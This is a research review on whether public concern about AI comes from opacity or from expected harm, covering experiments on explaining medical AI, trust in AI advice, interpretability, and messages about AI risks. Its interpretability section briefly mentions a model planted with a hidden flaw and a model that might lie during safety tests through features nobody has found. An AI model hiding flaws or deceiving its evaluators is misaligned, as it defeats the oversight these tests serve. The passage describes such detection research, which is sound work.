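Repeated surveys of the same people can remove some of these confounds. For example, Ana, an engineer, might get 15 of 18 questions about AI right and rate her concern as 2 out of 5, while Ben gets 9 right and rates his as 4. Comparing them suggests that each extra correct answer reduces concern by a third of a point. But if both get two more questions right a year later and their concern has not changed, something other than knowledge probably explains why Ben is more worried than Ana.

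Researchers can write a person's concern at a given time as

concern = *a* + *b* × knowledge + *e*,

where *a* covers everything about the person that stays the same, *b* is the effect of knowledge, and *e* is everything else that varies. Subtracting the first survey from the second leaves

change in concern = *b* × change in knowledge + change in *e*.

The term *a* has disappeared, so a stable difference such as a gloomy personality can no longer distort the estimate of *b*, but changes in *e* still can. For example, a frightening news story might make people worry more and also lead them to read about AI. With several surveys, researchers can check whether knowledge tends to rise before or after concern falls.

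A German research institute surveyed the same group of Americans six times, at two-month intervals, from September 2024 to July 2025. Faller, Henestrosa and colleagues describe the surveys in *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage*. They had finished collecting the data by January 2026 but were still analysing them, so there are no results yet on whether people who learned more became less worried.

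In Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien's *AI Trends_Wave5*, the fifth survey, people rate their own knowledge, predict their score on a test of AI and then judge whether 18 statements are true. They also say how sure they are of each answer, from 50% for a guess to 100%. Someone who gets 12 of the 18 right (67%) but is 85% sure on average is overconfident by 18 percentage points. Researchers can use these answers to separate what people know from how confident they are, and test which of the two is associated with concern.

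People then rate how concerned they are about AI and how likely it is to affect their lives negatively. The second rating measures at least the probability part of expected harm. They also say whether they dislike uncertain situations. If ambiguity aversion drives concern, learning about AI should calm the people who dislike uncertainty most, as long as it makes AI feel less uncertain to them.

One weakness of the test is that some of its statements are disputed. One statement is that language models have no real understanding of what they write, and informed people disagree about this. Another is that AI does not yet understand language as well as humans do, and the right answer may change as models improve. A person's opinion of AI could therefore raise or lower their score without any change in what they know.

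The survey also excluded anyone who neither used AI nor was open to using it in the following months. Those people may be among the most worried, so even a clear result would not show whether learning about AI would calm them. Participants also answered similar questions every two months, which may have led some to look up the answers or follow news about AI more closely.

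## Experiments that explain how an AI system works

The best experimental evidence that opacity matters is that explaining how a medical algorithm works can make people more willing to use it. Researchers chose at random who got an explanation, so they avoided the main problem with comparing experts and the public, who differ in much more than knowledge. But they measured willingness to use a particular tool, trust in it or reliance on its advice, not how worried people are about AI in society.

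### A skin cancer test

In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) asked why patients are reluctant to use medical AI even though it often outperforms doctors. They ran five experiments with 2,699 participants and registered their plans beforehand, which makes it harder to adjust an analysis to fit the results.

Boston University's *Understanding and utilizing algorithmic-based healthcare services* (2020) reports an experiment in which participants read that either a dermatologist or an algorithm would examine scans of their skin for cancer. They rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood the process, explained it in writing, and then rated their understanding again.

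After trying to explain what the dermatologist does, people lowered their average rating of their own understanding from 5.08 to 4.52. For the algorithm, the average hardly changed, from 3.99 to 3.83. People already knew they didn't understand the algorithm very well, but they had overestimated how well they understood the dermatologist. Psychologists call this kind of overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth.

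In two further experiments, half the participants saw a diagram of how the doctor or the algorithm reaches a diagnosis. One diagram used a checklist of a mole's asymmetry, border, colour and diameter. The other compared the patient's mole with collections of harmless and cancerous moles. Everyone then rated how likely they would be to use the service.

| | Understanding of the algorithm | Willingness to use the algorithm | Willingness to use the doctor |
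|---|---|---|---|
| One experiment: no diagram | 4.20 | 4.61 | 5.18 |
| One experiment: diagram | 5.71 | 5.31 | 5.32 |
| Other experiment: no diagram | 4.50 | 4.66 | 5.73 |
| Other experiment: diagram | 5.92 | 5.49 | 6.07 |

The diagram closed the gap between people's willingness to use a doctor and their willingness to use an algorithm in one experiment, and roughly halved it in the other.

Finally, the researchers bought Google ads for a real skin cancer app. One ad said that the algorithm checks whether moles are cancerous. The other added that it does so by comparing their shape, size and colour with those of cancerous moles. The ads appeared 14,013 times, and people clicked on the more detailed ad in 6.36% of its appearances, compared with 3.29% for the other. This shows that the effect also occurs outside questionnaires, though clicking on an ad requires much less trust than relying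 on an app for a diagnosis. Google also decides who sees each ad, so the two audiences may have differed.

It is less clear why the explanations worked. Someone who learns that an algorithm looks at the same warning signs as a dermatologist has less reason to find it mysterious and more reason to expect a correct diagnosis. The result is therefore consistent with both the direct hypothesis, that opacity itself makes people uneasy, and the mediated hypothesis, that opacity makes them expect more harm.

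The diagrams also raised subjective understanding, but nobody learns from one diagram how a neural network classifies images. The network may not use the four features on the checklist, and people who saw an inaccurate diagram might have felt that they understood the network just as well.

These experiments were about a service that patients can decline. After seeing the diagram, a person may become happy to have an algorithm check a mole but still worry that AI will take their job or help criminals, because the diagram contains no information about either.

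### Why human judgment seems less opaque

Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) asked in *The Human Black-Box* why people rarely complain that judges are black boxes, even though few can say how a judge weighs the evidence about a prisoner. In three experiments with about 400 online participants each, people rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood a decision by a human or an algorithm. Half had to explain the process before giving their rating.

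| Decision | Human, before explaining | Algorithm, before explaining | Human, after explaining | Algorithm, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a prisoner reoffend? | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| Is a job applicant suitable? | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Does a scan show disease? | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

Much of the apparent difference between humans and algorithms disappeared once people had to explain what they knew. Unlike in the skin cancer experiment, people also lost some confidence in their understanding of the algorithm. If opacity directly causes concern, asking people to explain AI should make them more worried about it. Bonezzi and colleagues did not ask about worry, but a question about it would be easy to add.

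The researchers think people project their own way of deciding onto other humans more than onto machines. To test this, they told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to judge whether a prisoner will reoffend, and told others that it is very difficult. Those who heard it was easy rated their understanding of judges higher (4.64 against 3.76), but both groups rated their understanding of the algorithm almost the same (3.96 against 3.99). In another experiment, people who first wrote about how they differ from a radiologist rated their understanding of radiologists at 3.25, compared with 4.17 for those who did not.

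According to the *Supplemental Materials for The Human Black-Box*, participants also demanded more transparency from algorithms than from humans in all three settings, by about 0.3 to 0.9 points on a seven-point scale. They wanted a fair amount of transparency from humans too.

Another experiment shows how much of people's distrust of algorithms a lack of understanding might explain. Three hundred participants imagined that a recruiter or an algorithm had rejected them for a job on the basis of a video interview. They trusted the algorithm's decision 1.18 points less than the recruiter's and rated their understanding of it 1.52 points lower. Each extra point of understanding went with 0.29 points more trust, so understanding accounts for

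1.52 × 0.29 = 0.44

points of the gap, or 37%. The other 63% comes from something else, such as a belief that algorithms make worse decisions or that a person should decide. Even the 37% may be too high, because someone who distrusts algorithms for another reason may also be quicker to say they don't understand them.

Gong, Tang and Peng (2024), in *The effect of subjective understanding on patients’ trust in AI*, found a similar pattern in China with robots that prepare drugs for infusion. They told 200 hospital patients that a pharmacist and a robot performed about equally well, and offered them a choice between the two. Only 13 chose the robot. This doesn't rule out expected harm as a reason, because patients may not have believed the claim about performance, or may have wanted a human to be responsible if something went wrong.

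In a later experiment, participants rated their understanding of the pharmacists' work at 5.24 and the robots' at 4.41. But on a three-question multiple-choice quiz, they averaged 1.14 correct answers about pharmacists and 0.95 about robots. Each question had three options, so guessing would give one correct answer on average, which means participants knew almost nothing about either.

In another experiment, reading a consent form that described the robots' work raised subjective understanding of the robots from 3.72 to 5.19. Gong and colleagues concluded that the form also increased trust, but they inferred this from a statistical model in which understanding leads to trust. This is weaker evidence than directly comparing trust with and without the form.

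### Why people want explanations

People can want an explanation without being afraid. In the citizens' juries in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, jurors valued explanations partly because they help people learn and improve their prospects. A job applicant who knows why they were rejected can do better next time. Jurors also thought explanations would help humans find and fix bias, a reason more closely tied to preventing harm.

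Experiments by Nussberger and colleagues help distinguish wanting an explanation of AI from feeling threatened by it. The researchers asked 170 Americans how important it was that AI be explainable in 20 uses. Half read about AI that recommends, and half about AI that decides. The median rating was 4 out of 5 in both groups, with no significant difference. Germans who rated AI in lending, hiring and medicine, by contrast, felt much more threatened by AI that decides than by AI that recommends. The two studies used different questions in different countries, but together they suggest that people dislike handing decisions to AI for reasons other than a greater need for explanation.

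The consequences of a decision mattered more. When Nussberger and colleagues raised the stakes in five uses of AI, such as allocating vaccines or hiring, participants rated an explanation 0.85 points more important on a five-point scale. They rated it 0.49 points more important when the AI was allocating something scarce.

Yet high stakes also made people more willing to give up an explanation in return for accuracy. Both findings make sense if people want an explanation largely as protection against a bad outcome. When a mistake could kill someone, a correct decision matters even more than knowing why the AI made it. This fits the mediated hypothesis better than the direct one.

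However, the effect of stakes on that trade-off shrank to just 0.06 standard deviations when each participant saw only one combination of stakes and scarcity. Participants still clearly preferred accuracy to explanation overall. Nussberger and colleagues note that they had defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which may have made it sound especially attractive.

### Reassurance and warranted trust

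An explanation can make people feel better about a system without helping them judge it. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2025), in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that people feel they understand an algorithm better if they believe they could read an explanation of it, even if they never do. This feeling can lead them to rely on the algorithm without good reason.

Reassurance is any increase in trust or decrease in worry. Trust is warranted only if it tracks the system's reliability, so an explanation that builds warranted trust should make people rely more on good advice and less on bad advice.

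Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, tested this with 257 medical students in China. Each student read 15 real clinical cases and divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was correct about 73% of the time, and divided the points again. Some students saw only the advice, while others also saw the reasons for it, such as pain in the lower right of the abdomen and a high white blood cell count. Students earned more money for more accurate probabilities.

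The table shows the average probability that students gave to the correct diagnosis after seeing the advice.

| | AI advice was right | AI advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 87.4% | 14.3% |
| Advice with an explanation | 93.7% | 9.4% |

Explanations made good advice more helpful and bad advice more harmful. Because the advice was usually right, the overall effect was positive:

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = 3.3 percentage points.

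If the effects stayed the same size with a less accurate AI, explanations would do more harm than good once the AI was right less than

4.9 / (4.9 + 6.3) = 44%

of the time. The article is inconsistent about the exact effects, however. Its abstract gives a benefit of 4.3 points and a harm of 4.6, which would move the break-even point to 52%.

The most worrying result is that wrong advice misled students who had initially been right, and adding an explanation made this considerably worse. Before seeing the advice, these students gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 79.9%. This fell to 35.7% after they saw the advice alone and to 21.3% if they also saw an explanation.

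Khanna and colleagues also worked out how accurate the students seemed to think the AI was. Suppose a student gives a diagnosis a 40% chance, and then the AI recommends it. If the AI is right 73% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over the other four diagnoses, the student's new estimate should be

(0.4 × 0.73) / (0.4 × 0.73 + 0.6 × 0.27 / 4) = 88%.

A student who goes up to 95% instead is treating the AI as if it were right 88% of the time. That is about how students treated correct advice with an explanation, on average. The full results were:

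| | Implied accuracy, right advice | Implied accuracy, wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 83.9% | 75.8% | 8.1 points |
| Advice with an explanation | 88.2% | 79.2% | 9.0 points |

Students trusted the AI too much even without an explanation. An explanation increased their trust in wrong advice almost as much as in right advice, so it hardly helped them tell the two apart. Some of the extra trust may have been reasonable, because a list of relevant symptoms is evidence about the patient as well as about the AI. But a student who could judge that evidence well should have become less confident in the wrong advice.

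Other experiments support the same conclusion. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each examined 80 chest X-rays with help from an AI that made mistakes in both its advice and its explanations. Explanations improved performance when both the advice and the explanation were correct. But when the advice was wrong, a correct explanation misled participants into agreeing with the advice.

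*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) offers a likely reason. In its experiment, people got AI advice about cars. Explanations made them follow correct advice more often, but did not make them significantly better at overruling wrong advice. The explanations described how the system had reached its advice but added no evidence about the car. If an AI is usually right, people who follow it more often will make better decisions overall, so a rise in accuracy doesn't prove they have learned when to trust it.

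*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, in which a biased AI with explanations reduced their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. That drop includes the harm done by the biased advice itself, so it doesn't show that the explanations made things worse, only that they failed to reveal the bias to people with medical training.

Not every explanation has this effect. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, ordinary people interpreting radiology reports sometimes switched from a wrong answer to the right one after seeing the AI's explanation for its own wrong answer. A faulty explanation can show that an answer is wrong, at least when readers know enough to spot the fault. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, an explanation did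 not significantly increase how often people followed the AI's suggestion. Several participants commented that the AI's reasons did not seem physiologically plausible.

Explaining how an algorithm works can even make people less likely to follow its advice. In *How Algorithm Complexity Drives the Effects on Use of Advice*, Haubitz et al. gave two groups the same advice from a fairly simple algorithm and told one group how it worked. That group followed the advice less often, although participants had said they would appreciate transparency. Perhaps the method looked too simple to be good. People who find AI magical tend to be keener to use it, so an explanation that makes it seem less magical may make them less willing to use it without making them more worried.

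HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) describes a study led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which the benefits and risks of explaining AI for skin disease also varied with users' expertise. It is therefore risky to predict the public's reactions from experiments on medical students, and vice versa.

### What researchers can see inside a model

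The reasons GPT-4o gives for a diagnosis are more text from the same model, and they may not match the computation that produced the diagnosis. Mechanistic transparency would mean having information about that computation, which even a specialist cannot get just by asking the model.

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them through many layers of calculation. Interpretability researchers look for features, which are patterns in those numbers that correspond to concepts. They can strengthen or weaken a feature to test whether it affects what the model writes. When Anthropic's researchers strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began to bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Changing a feature and observing the result gives better evidence that the feature affects the model's writing than a correlation would.

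Researchers can also trace some chains of features. Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with the idea of a capital to produce "Austin". He also describes a test in which one team gave a model a hidden flaw and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some using interpretability tools.

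Researchers can explain parts of some answers and can sometimes find a problem, but they cannot yet give a complete account of a large model. Anthropic identified 30 million features in a medium-sized model, which would be at most 3% of the total if even a small model has a billion.

Gaps like these make it especially hard to prove that something is absent. Suppose a feature known to be active when a model writes lies stays inactive during a safety test. The model may be honest, or it may be using another feature to lie that nobody has found. Amodei wants interpretability to become something like a highly accurate MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's workings, and in 2025 Anthropic aimed for it to detect most problems with models reliably by 2027.

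Even a perfect scan of a model's inner workings would address only some of the public's worries. It could show whether the model was planning to deceive its users, which is relevant to fears of losing control of AI, but it couldn't show how many people will lose their jobs.

### Why an honest explanation could raise concern

An accurate leaflet about chatbots would explain that developers train a chatbot on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train it further to give useful answers. Many people don't know this, so learning it would remove some lay ignorance. The leaflet would also have to cover expert ignorance, because nobody can fully explain why the chatbot gives a particular answer. A reader who had assumed that the engineers understood everything might then find AI more opaque than before.

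The experiments on skin cancer and infusion robots showed how people respond when they learn that a system makes sense. Their explanations described an orderly process and did not suggest that experts themselves lacked understanding of it. People may respond quite differently to learning that nobody fully understands a system, which these experiments did not test.

Amodei's remark that outsiders are often alarmed by this news is one executive's impression, and the outsiders who discuss AI with him are probably not typical of the public. The remark also doesn't show whether they are alarmed by the ignorance itself or by the harm it might lead to.

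How the public as a whole would react depends partly on what people believe already. Suppose 70% of people assume that engineers understand an AI system and expect it to fail in 0.1% of uses, while 30% are suspicious and expect 5%. The average estimate is

0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 5% = 1.57%.

Now suppose everyone learns that nobody can tell which figure is right, so they give each an equal chance and settle on 2.55%. The average has risen by more than half, even though 30% of people now expect fewer failures than before. If 70% had been suspicious at first, the same news would have lowered the average from 3.53% to 2.55%. So to predict the effect of an honest explanation, researchers would need to know how many people believe that AI developers understand their own models.

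News of progress in interpretability could also either reduce or increase public concern. A report that researchers have found a deception feature might reassure people that someone is checking, or it might lead them to think that chatbots are deceptive. Research on how the public reacts to interpretability findings is hard to find, so both possibilities are guesses.

An inexpensive experiment could settle much of this question. Researchers could give one group a plain account of how a chatbot works, a second group the same account plus a statement that the chatbot's developers cannot fully explain its answers, and a control group an unrelated text. They would then measure perceived opacity, expected harm and concern separately.

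## Experiments that change what people read about AI in general

Reading about the harms of AI can quickly make people more negative about it. Reading about how AI works has had smaller effects, and not always in the same direction. These results fit expected harm better than opacity as the main source of concern. However, only one of these experiments measured concern directly, and none varied both how likely harm was and how well people understood the system.

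These experiments used articles, headlines, videos or a lecture about AI in general rather than medical AI. Some of these messages were about harm, such as pollution or human extinction, and others were about how an AI system produces its outputs. If a message about harm changes people's views without explaining how AI works, opacity is unlikely to be the reason. The effect of a message about how AI works is harder to interpret, because the message can change both how opaque AI seems and how much harm people expect from it.

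### Messages about harm

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave each of 2,142 Americans a short text about AI's environmental benefits, one about its environmental costs, or no text. People then rated the effect they expected AI to have on the environment, from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). Those who read no text gave an average rating of 8.5. The text about benefits raised ratings by 20.5 points, and the one about costs lowered them by 29.4.

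The negative text also lowered people's ratings of how AI would affect humanity by 10.5 points. The text was about energy use, and a data centre uses the same electricity whether or not anyone understands the models running in it. Opacity can therefore hardly explain the drop, as the harm-only hypothesis predicts. However, the experiment measured what people expected AI to do, not how worried they were.

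Both texts made people feel slightly less informed about AI and the environment, by 3.7 to 5.3 points on a 100-point scale. The positive text still made people more hopeful, so if feeling less informed turned them against AI at all, the effect was too small to prevent this. However, feeling uninformed about AI's energy use is different from finding its workings opaque.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested longer texts by giving 815 Americans without a computer science background seven or eight pages of articles to read. They questioned the participants before and after. Two of the five sets of articles were about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and two were about recommendation systems such as Netflix's. For each technology, one set described it in human-like terms and the other in plain language.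 The researchers included the fifth set, called "Doomsday" and about catastrophic risks, to check that reading could change opinions at all.

The table shows how average answers changed on five-point scales. Positive numbers mean people became more positive about AI's effect on society, more confident in safety testing, or more inclined to think humans could lose control.

| Articles | People | Effect on society | Safety testing works | Humans could lose control |
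|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | 175 | +0.13 | +0.18 | −0.29 |
| Language models, plain wording | 162 | +0.13 | +0.27 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | 191 | +0.10 | +0.16 | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | 190 | +0.05 | +0.13 | −0.69 |
| Doomsday | 97 | −0.40 | −0.32 | −0.14 |

Only the question about AI's effect on society was the same before and after reading. The later questions about losing control included more extreme statements, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn AI off, which probably explains why agreement fell in every group. Comparing the groups with each other is therefore safer. Relative to the average of the other four groups, Doomsday readers became 0.5 points more negative about AI's effect on society and 0.5 points less confident in safety testing.

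Participants' answers about whether AI would replace doctors, teachers and other workers hardly changed, so the articles didn't simply make them gloomier about everything. This result also fits the idea that people respond to the particular harms they read about. But the question about AI's effect on society measures an overall judgment, which is closer to expected harm than to worry.

### Do warnings about extinction crowd out other risks?

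*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments testing whether warnings about extinction make people care less about present harms. This could happen if people can only worry about so much. The experiments were run in 2024 with 3,000, 3,000 and 4,800 people. The first and third took place in the United States, and the second was split equally between the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants read five headlines and opening paragraphs about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, while a control group read none.

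The table shows how reading about existential risks changed people's ratings compared with the control group.

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harms (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

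The researchers had planned to test 69 hypotheses, and with so many tests some results will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only the increases of 0.28, 0.25 and 0.18 remained significant. The only sign of distraction was the drop of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate harms, which narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger third experiment.

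The headlines therefore raised at least part of expected harm. Both the mediated and the harm-only hypotheses require this if such warnings are to cause concern. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how significant they would be, but not how worried they were about each risk. University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* nevertheless says the results show that people worry more about present risks than about future catastrophes.

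People rated existential harms as less likely than immediate ones but about equally significant if they occurred. This is odd if "significant" means severe, since extinction is much worse than a biased hiring decision. Multiplying likelihood by significance would therefore give a poor estimate of expected harm.

The experiments also studied individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that warnings about extinction could still divert funding or regulators' attention from present harms, even if the public remains just as aware of those harms.

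### More detail about the same risks

*Study Report*, by Travis M., describes an experiment that did measure concern. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans how concerned they were about 16 risks of AI, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). For each risk, 200 people read a one-sentence definition, and the other 203 also read a longer description with examples. The description of job losses, for instance, mentioned the Luddites and Amazon's attempt to run shops without cashiers.

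People who read the longer descriptions were 0.14 points more concerned on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Travis M. concludes that more detail does not meaningfully increase concern, and suggests that people may already have had firm views or been very worried. But the median score was 2.63 out of 4, so concern still had room to rise.

The experiment compared short warnings with long ones, so it can't show the effect of a warning compared with none. Clearer Thinking also asked about general concern before and after people read about the risks, which could help show that effect, but the article doesn't give the result.

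Travis M. also concludes that lack of knowledge is not the main source of concern. The experiment can't establish this, because the longer descriptions were mainly about what AI might do, not how it works. Better evidence comes from people's ratings of their own knowledge of AI, which had almost no correlation with their concern (−0.06, 95% confidence interval roughly −0.16 to 0.04). This counts against the direct hypothesis, which predicts that people who feel they understand AI better will worry less. But only one participant claimed to have no knowledge of AI and only ten called themselves experts, so the result is weak evidence about either extreme.

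People were most concerned about misinformation, scams and authoritarian control, all of which involve people misusing AI. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, came 13th, and the possibility that AI itself could suffer came last. People who were concerned about one risk tended to be concerned about the others (average correlation 0.48). Knowledge, politics, income, gender and other personal characteristics together explained only 8% of the differences in average concern.

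### What a null result can rule out

A result that is not significant could mean that the longer descriptions had no effect, or that the experiment was too small to detect one. Researchers usually want 80% power, an 80% chance of finding an effect if it exists. For two groups of equal size and the usual 5% significance threshold, the number of people needed in each group is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² = 15.7 / *d*²,

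where *d* is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the desired power. With 200 people per group, the smallest effect the experiment can reliably detect is

*d* = √(15.7 / 200) = 0.28.

To detect an effect of 0.1, it would need 15.7 / 0.1² = 1,570 people per group, almost eight times as many.

Travis M. does not give the standard deviation of the concern scores. If it was about 0.9 points, a difference of 0.14 points is 0.16 standard deviations, and an experiment of this size would detect such an effect only about a third of the time. The 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.04 to 0.32 points. So a large increase in concern is unlikely, but the experiment does not rule out one of about 8% of the scale. In the first experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines about existential risk raised ratings of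 what AI could do by 7% of that scale.

Hou and colleagues found a clear effect with only 97 Doomsday readers because the effect was larger and they compared each person's answers before and after reading, which removes stable differences between people from the comparison.

### A lecture about extinction

Views can also change after a lecture, though it is harder to say why. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard University event in March 2026. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in a 13-minute talk that sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions.

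People estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 who answered both surveys, the median rose from 50% to 70%. This overstates the change. People chose from seven ranges, and each median is the midpoint of a range, so one person moving from "40–60%" to "60–80%" can shift the median by 20 points. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people did not change their answer.

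The largest increases were among people who had heard or read little about the arguments for existential risk:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

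These categories measure people's familiarity with arguments about risk, not their knowledge of how AI works. People who already knew the arguments had presumably taken them into account, so hearing them again gave them less reason to change their minds. The pattern therefore doesn't show that people who find AI opaque are easier to frighten. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event, and the event may have affected how much people thought they had known beforehand.

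The event probably caused the increase, since little else could have changed so many people's answers in about an hour. But without a control group, it is unclear how much came from the arguments, from pressure to agree with the speaker, or from thinking harder about the question the second time. Half the audience could have served as a control group by attending a lecture on another subject and answering the same surveys. Another 40 people completed only the first survey, and if sceptics were more likely to leave early, the remaining answers exaggerate the effect.

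The result applies to a limited group because the audience chose to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate was already 50% before the talk began. AI researchers gave a median of 5% on a similar question in a 2023 survey, though that question did not ask them to assume largely unimpeded development. People who already take extinction seriously may be easier to persuade than the public, or their estimates may have less room to rise.

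The event is evidence that arguments can change the probability people assign to a catastrophe, which is one part of expected harm. As people's estimates of the risk rose, their confidence in those estimates also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares did not ask how much AI worried or puzzled people, so the result does not help distinguish between the three hypotheses.

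### Messages about how AI works

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether explaining how AI works reassures people about AI in general. In the study, 470 Americans without specialist knowledge watched one of three videos, each less than five minutes long, or no video. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools, and the third presented them as companions.

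People who watched the machine video felt more positive about language models than those who watched nothing, with averages of 4.98 and 4.48 on a seven-point scale. The difference is about 0.37 standard deviations, estimated from the published confidence intervals. Chen and colleagues report this difference only for the machine video, which is some evidence that not just any pleasant video would have the same effect.

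The direct hypothesis predicts this result, and so does the mediated one if an orderly mechanism led people to expect less harm. Chen and colleagues did not measure expected harm or concern. In a later experiment with 604 people, the machine video also made people less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers, so it did not simply make them more trusting.

In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) found that explaining how chatbots work may instead reduce trust. They asked 500 US adults about using chatbots for health information. A control group of 116 saw only the usual disclaimer that AI can make mistakes. The others read cards describing either general risks or risks specific to health. Some of them first read cards explaining why such risks arise, for example because chatbots generate text from probabilities and their sources are hard to trace.

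The risk cards reduced trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, or by 0.45 standard deviations. Trust was a further 0.21 standard deviations lower among people who also read about the mechanism, though this difference was not quite significant (*p* = 0.071). The experiment averaged fewer than 200 people on each side of this comparison, too few to reliably detect an effect that small.

If the drop is real, it probably happened because the cards explained why chatbots fail, whereas the diagrams in the skin cancer experiments explained how an algorithm reaches a diagnosis. This would fit the mediated hypothesis. The direct hypothesis could explain the drop only if the cards made chatbots seem more opaque. They may have done so, since they mentioned that chatbots' sources are hard to trace. Zhou and colleagues did not ask how well people felt they understood chatbots after reading the cards.

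In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, both sets of articles about language models included one explaining that nobody fully understands these models. None of the articles about recommendation systems covered this subject. Readers of the language-model articles became slightly more positive about AI's effect on society, by 0.13 points, compared with 0.07 for readers of the other articles. This evidence is preliminary, but it gives no sign that learning about experts' ignorance turned people against AI.

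People who read about language models did score 0.37 points higher on questions about losing control than people who read about recommendation systems. But one of the three questions was whether AI systems may act in ways that nobody fully understands, and these readers had just read an article making a similar point. Unlike the other set, the articles about language models also included an explanation of how they work and an OpenAI announcement of a more capable model, either of which could have offset any alarm.

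Describing language models in human-like terms made little difference. One version said nobody understands how they "think and make the decisions they do", and the other said nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. The results for views of AI's effect on society were about eight times as likely if human-like wording had no effect as they were under Hou and colleagues' alternative hypothesis, which allowed for effects of various sizes. Both versions had the same content, so the comparison tests the effect of writing style rather than of opacity or harm.

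### The missing experiment

Zhou and colleagues varied the explanation of how the AI works and the kind of risk, but not the probability of harm. They argue that nobody can reliably estimate how often a general-purpose chatbot causes harm. A cleaner experiment could use a narrower system, such as an AI that pays household bills and costs the customer $1,000 each time it fails.

Half the participants would learn from the system's audited records that it fails in 0.1% of uses, and the other half that it fails in 5%. Within each half, some would read an accurate explanation of how the system works, and the rest would read an equally long text about the company's history. This gives four groups, or cells. Everyone would then rate how well they understand the system, estimate how often it fails and how much harm a failure causes, and say how worried they are about the system and about AI in society.

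Suppose that concern about the system, on a scale from 0 to 10, starts at 1 and rises by one point for each percentage point in the failure rate people expect. Under the direct hypothesis, getting no explanation adds two points. Under the mediated hypothesis, people who can't see how the system works doubt the reassuring figure. With the weights from the earlier failure-rate example, they expect failure in 2.55% of uses, while people who get an explanation expect 1.08%. People who hear that the rate is 5% believe it whether or not they get an explanation.

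The predictions for concern, with expected harm per use in brackets, are:

| Hypothesis | 0.1%, no explanation | 0.1%, explanation | 5%, no explanation | 5%, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3.1 ($1) | 1.1 ($1) | 8.0 ($50) | 6.0 ($50) |
| Mediated | 3.6 ($25.50) | 2.1 ($10.80) | 6.0 ($50) | 6.0 ($50) |
| Harm-only | 1.1 ($1) | 1.1 ($1) | 6.0 ($50) | 6.0 ($50) |

The invented numbers illustrate the pattern each hypothesis predicts. All three hypotheses predict more concern when failures are more common, so that result alone would not distinguish them. Under the direct hypothesis, the explanation reduces concern equally at both failure rates and leaves expected harm unchanged. Under the mediated hypothesis, it reduces concern only where it reduces expected harm. Under the harm-only hypothesis, it changes neither concern nor expected harm.

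The question about understanding checks whether the explanation made people feel they understand the system better. If it didn't, finding no change in concern would not be evidence for or against opacity as a cause. Adding two groups who aren't told a failure rate, one with the explanation and one without, would show how much harm people expect when they have to guess.

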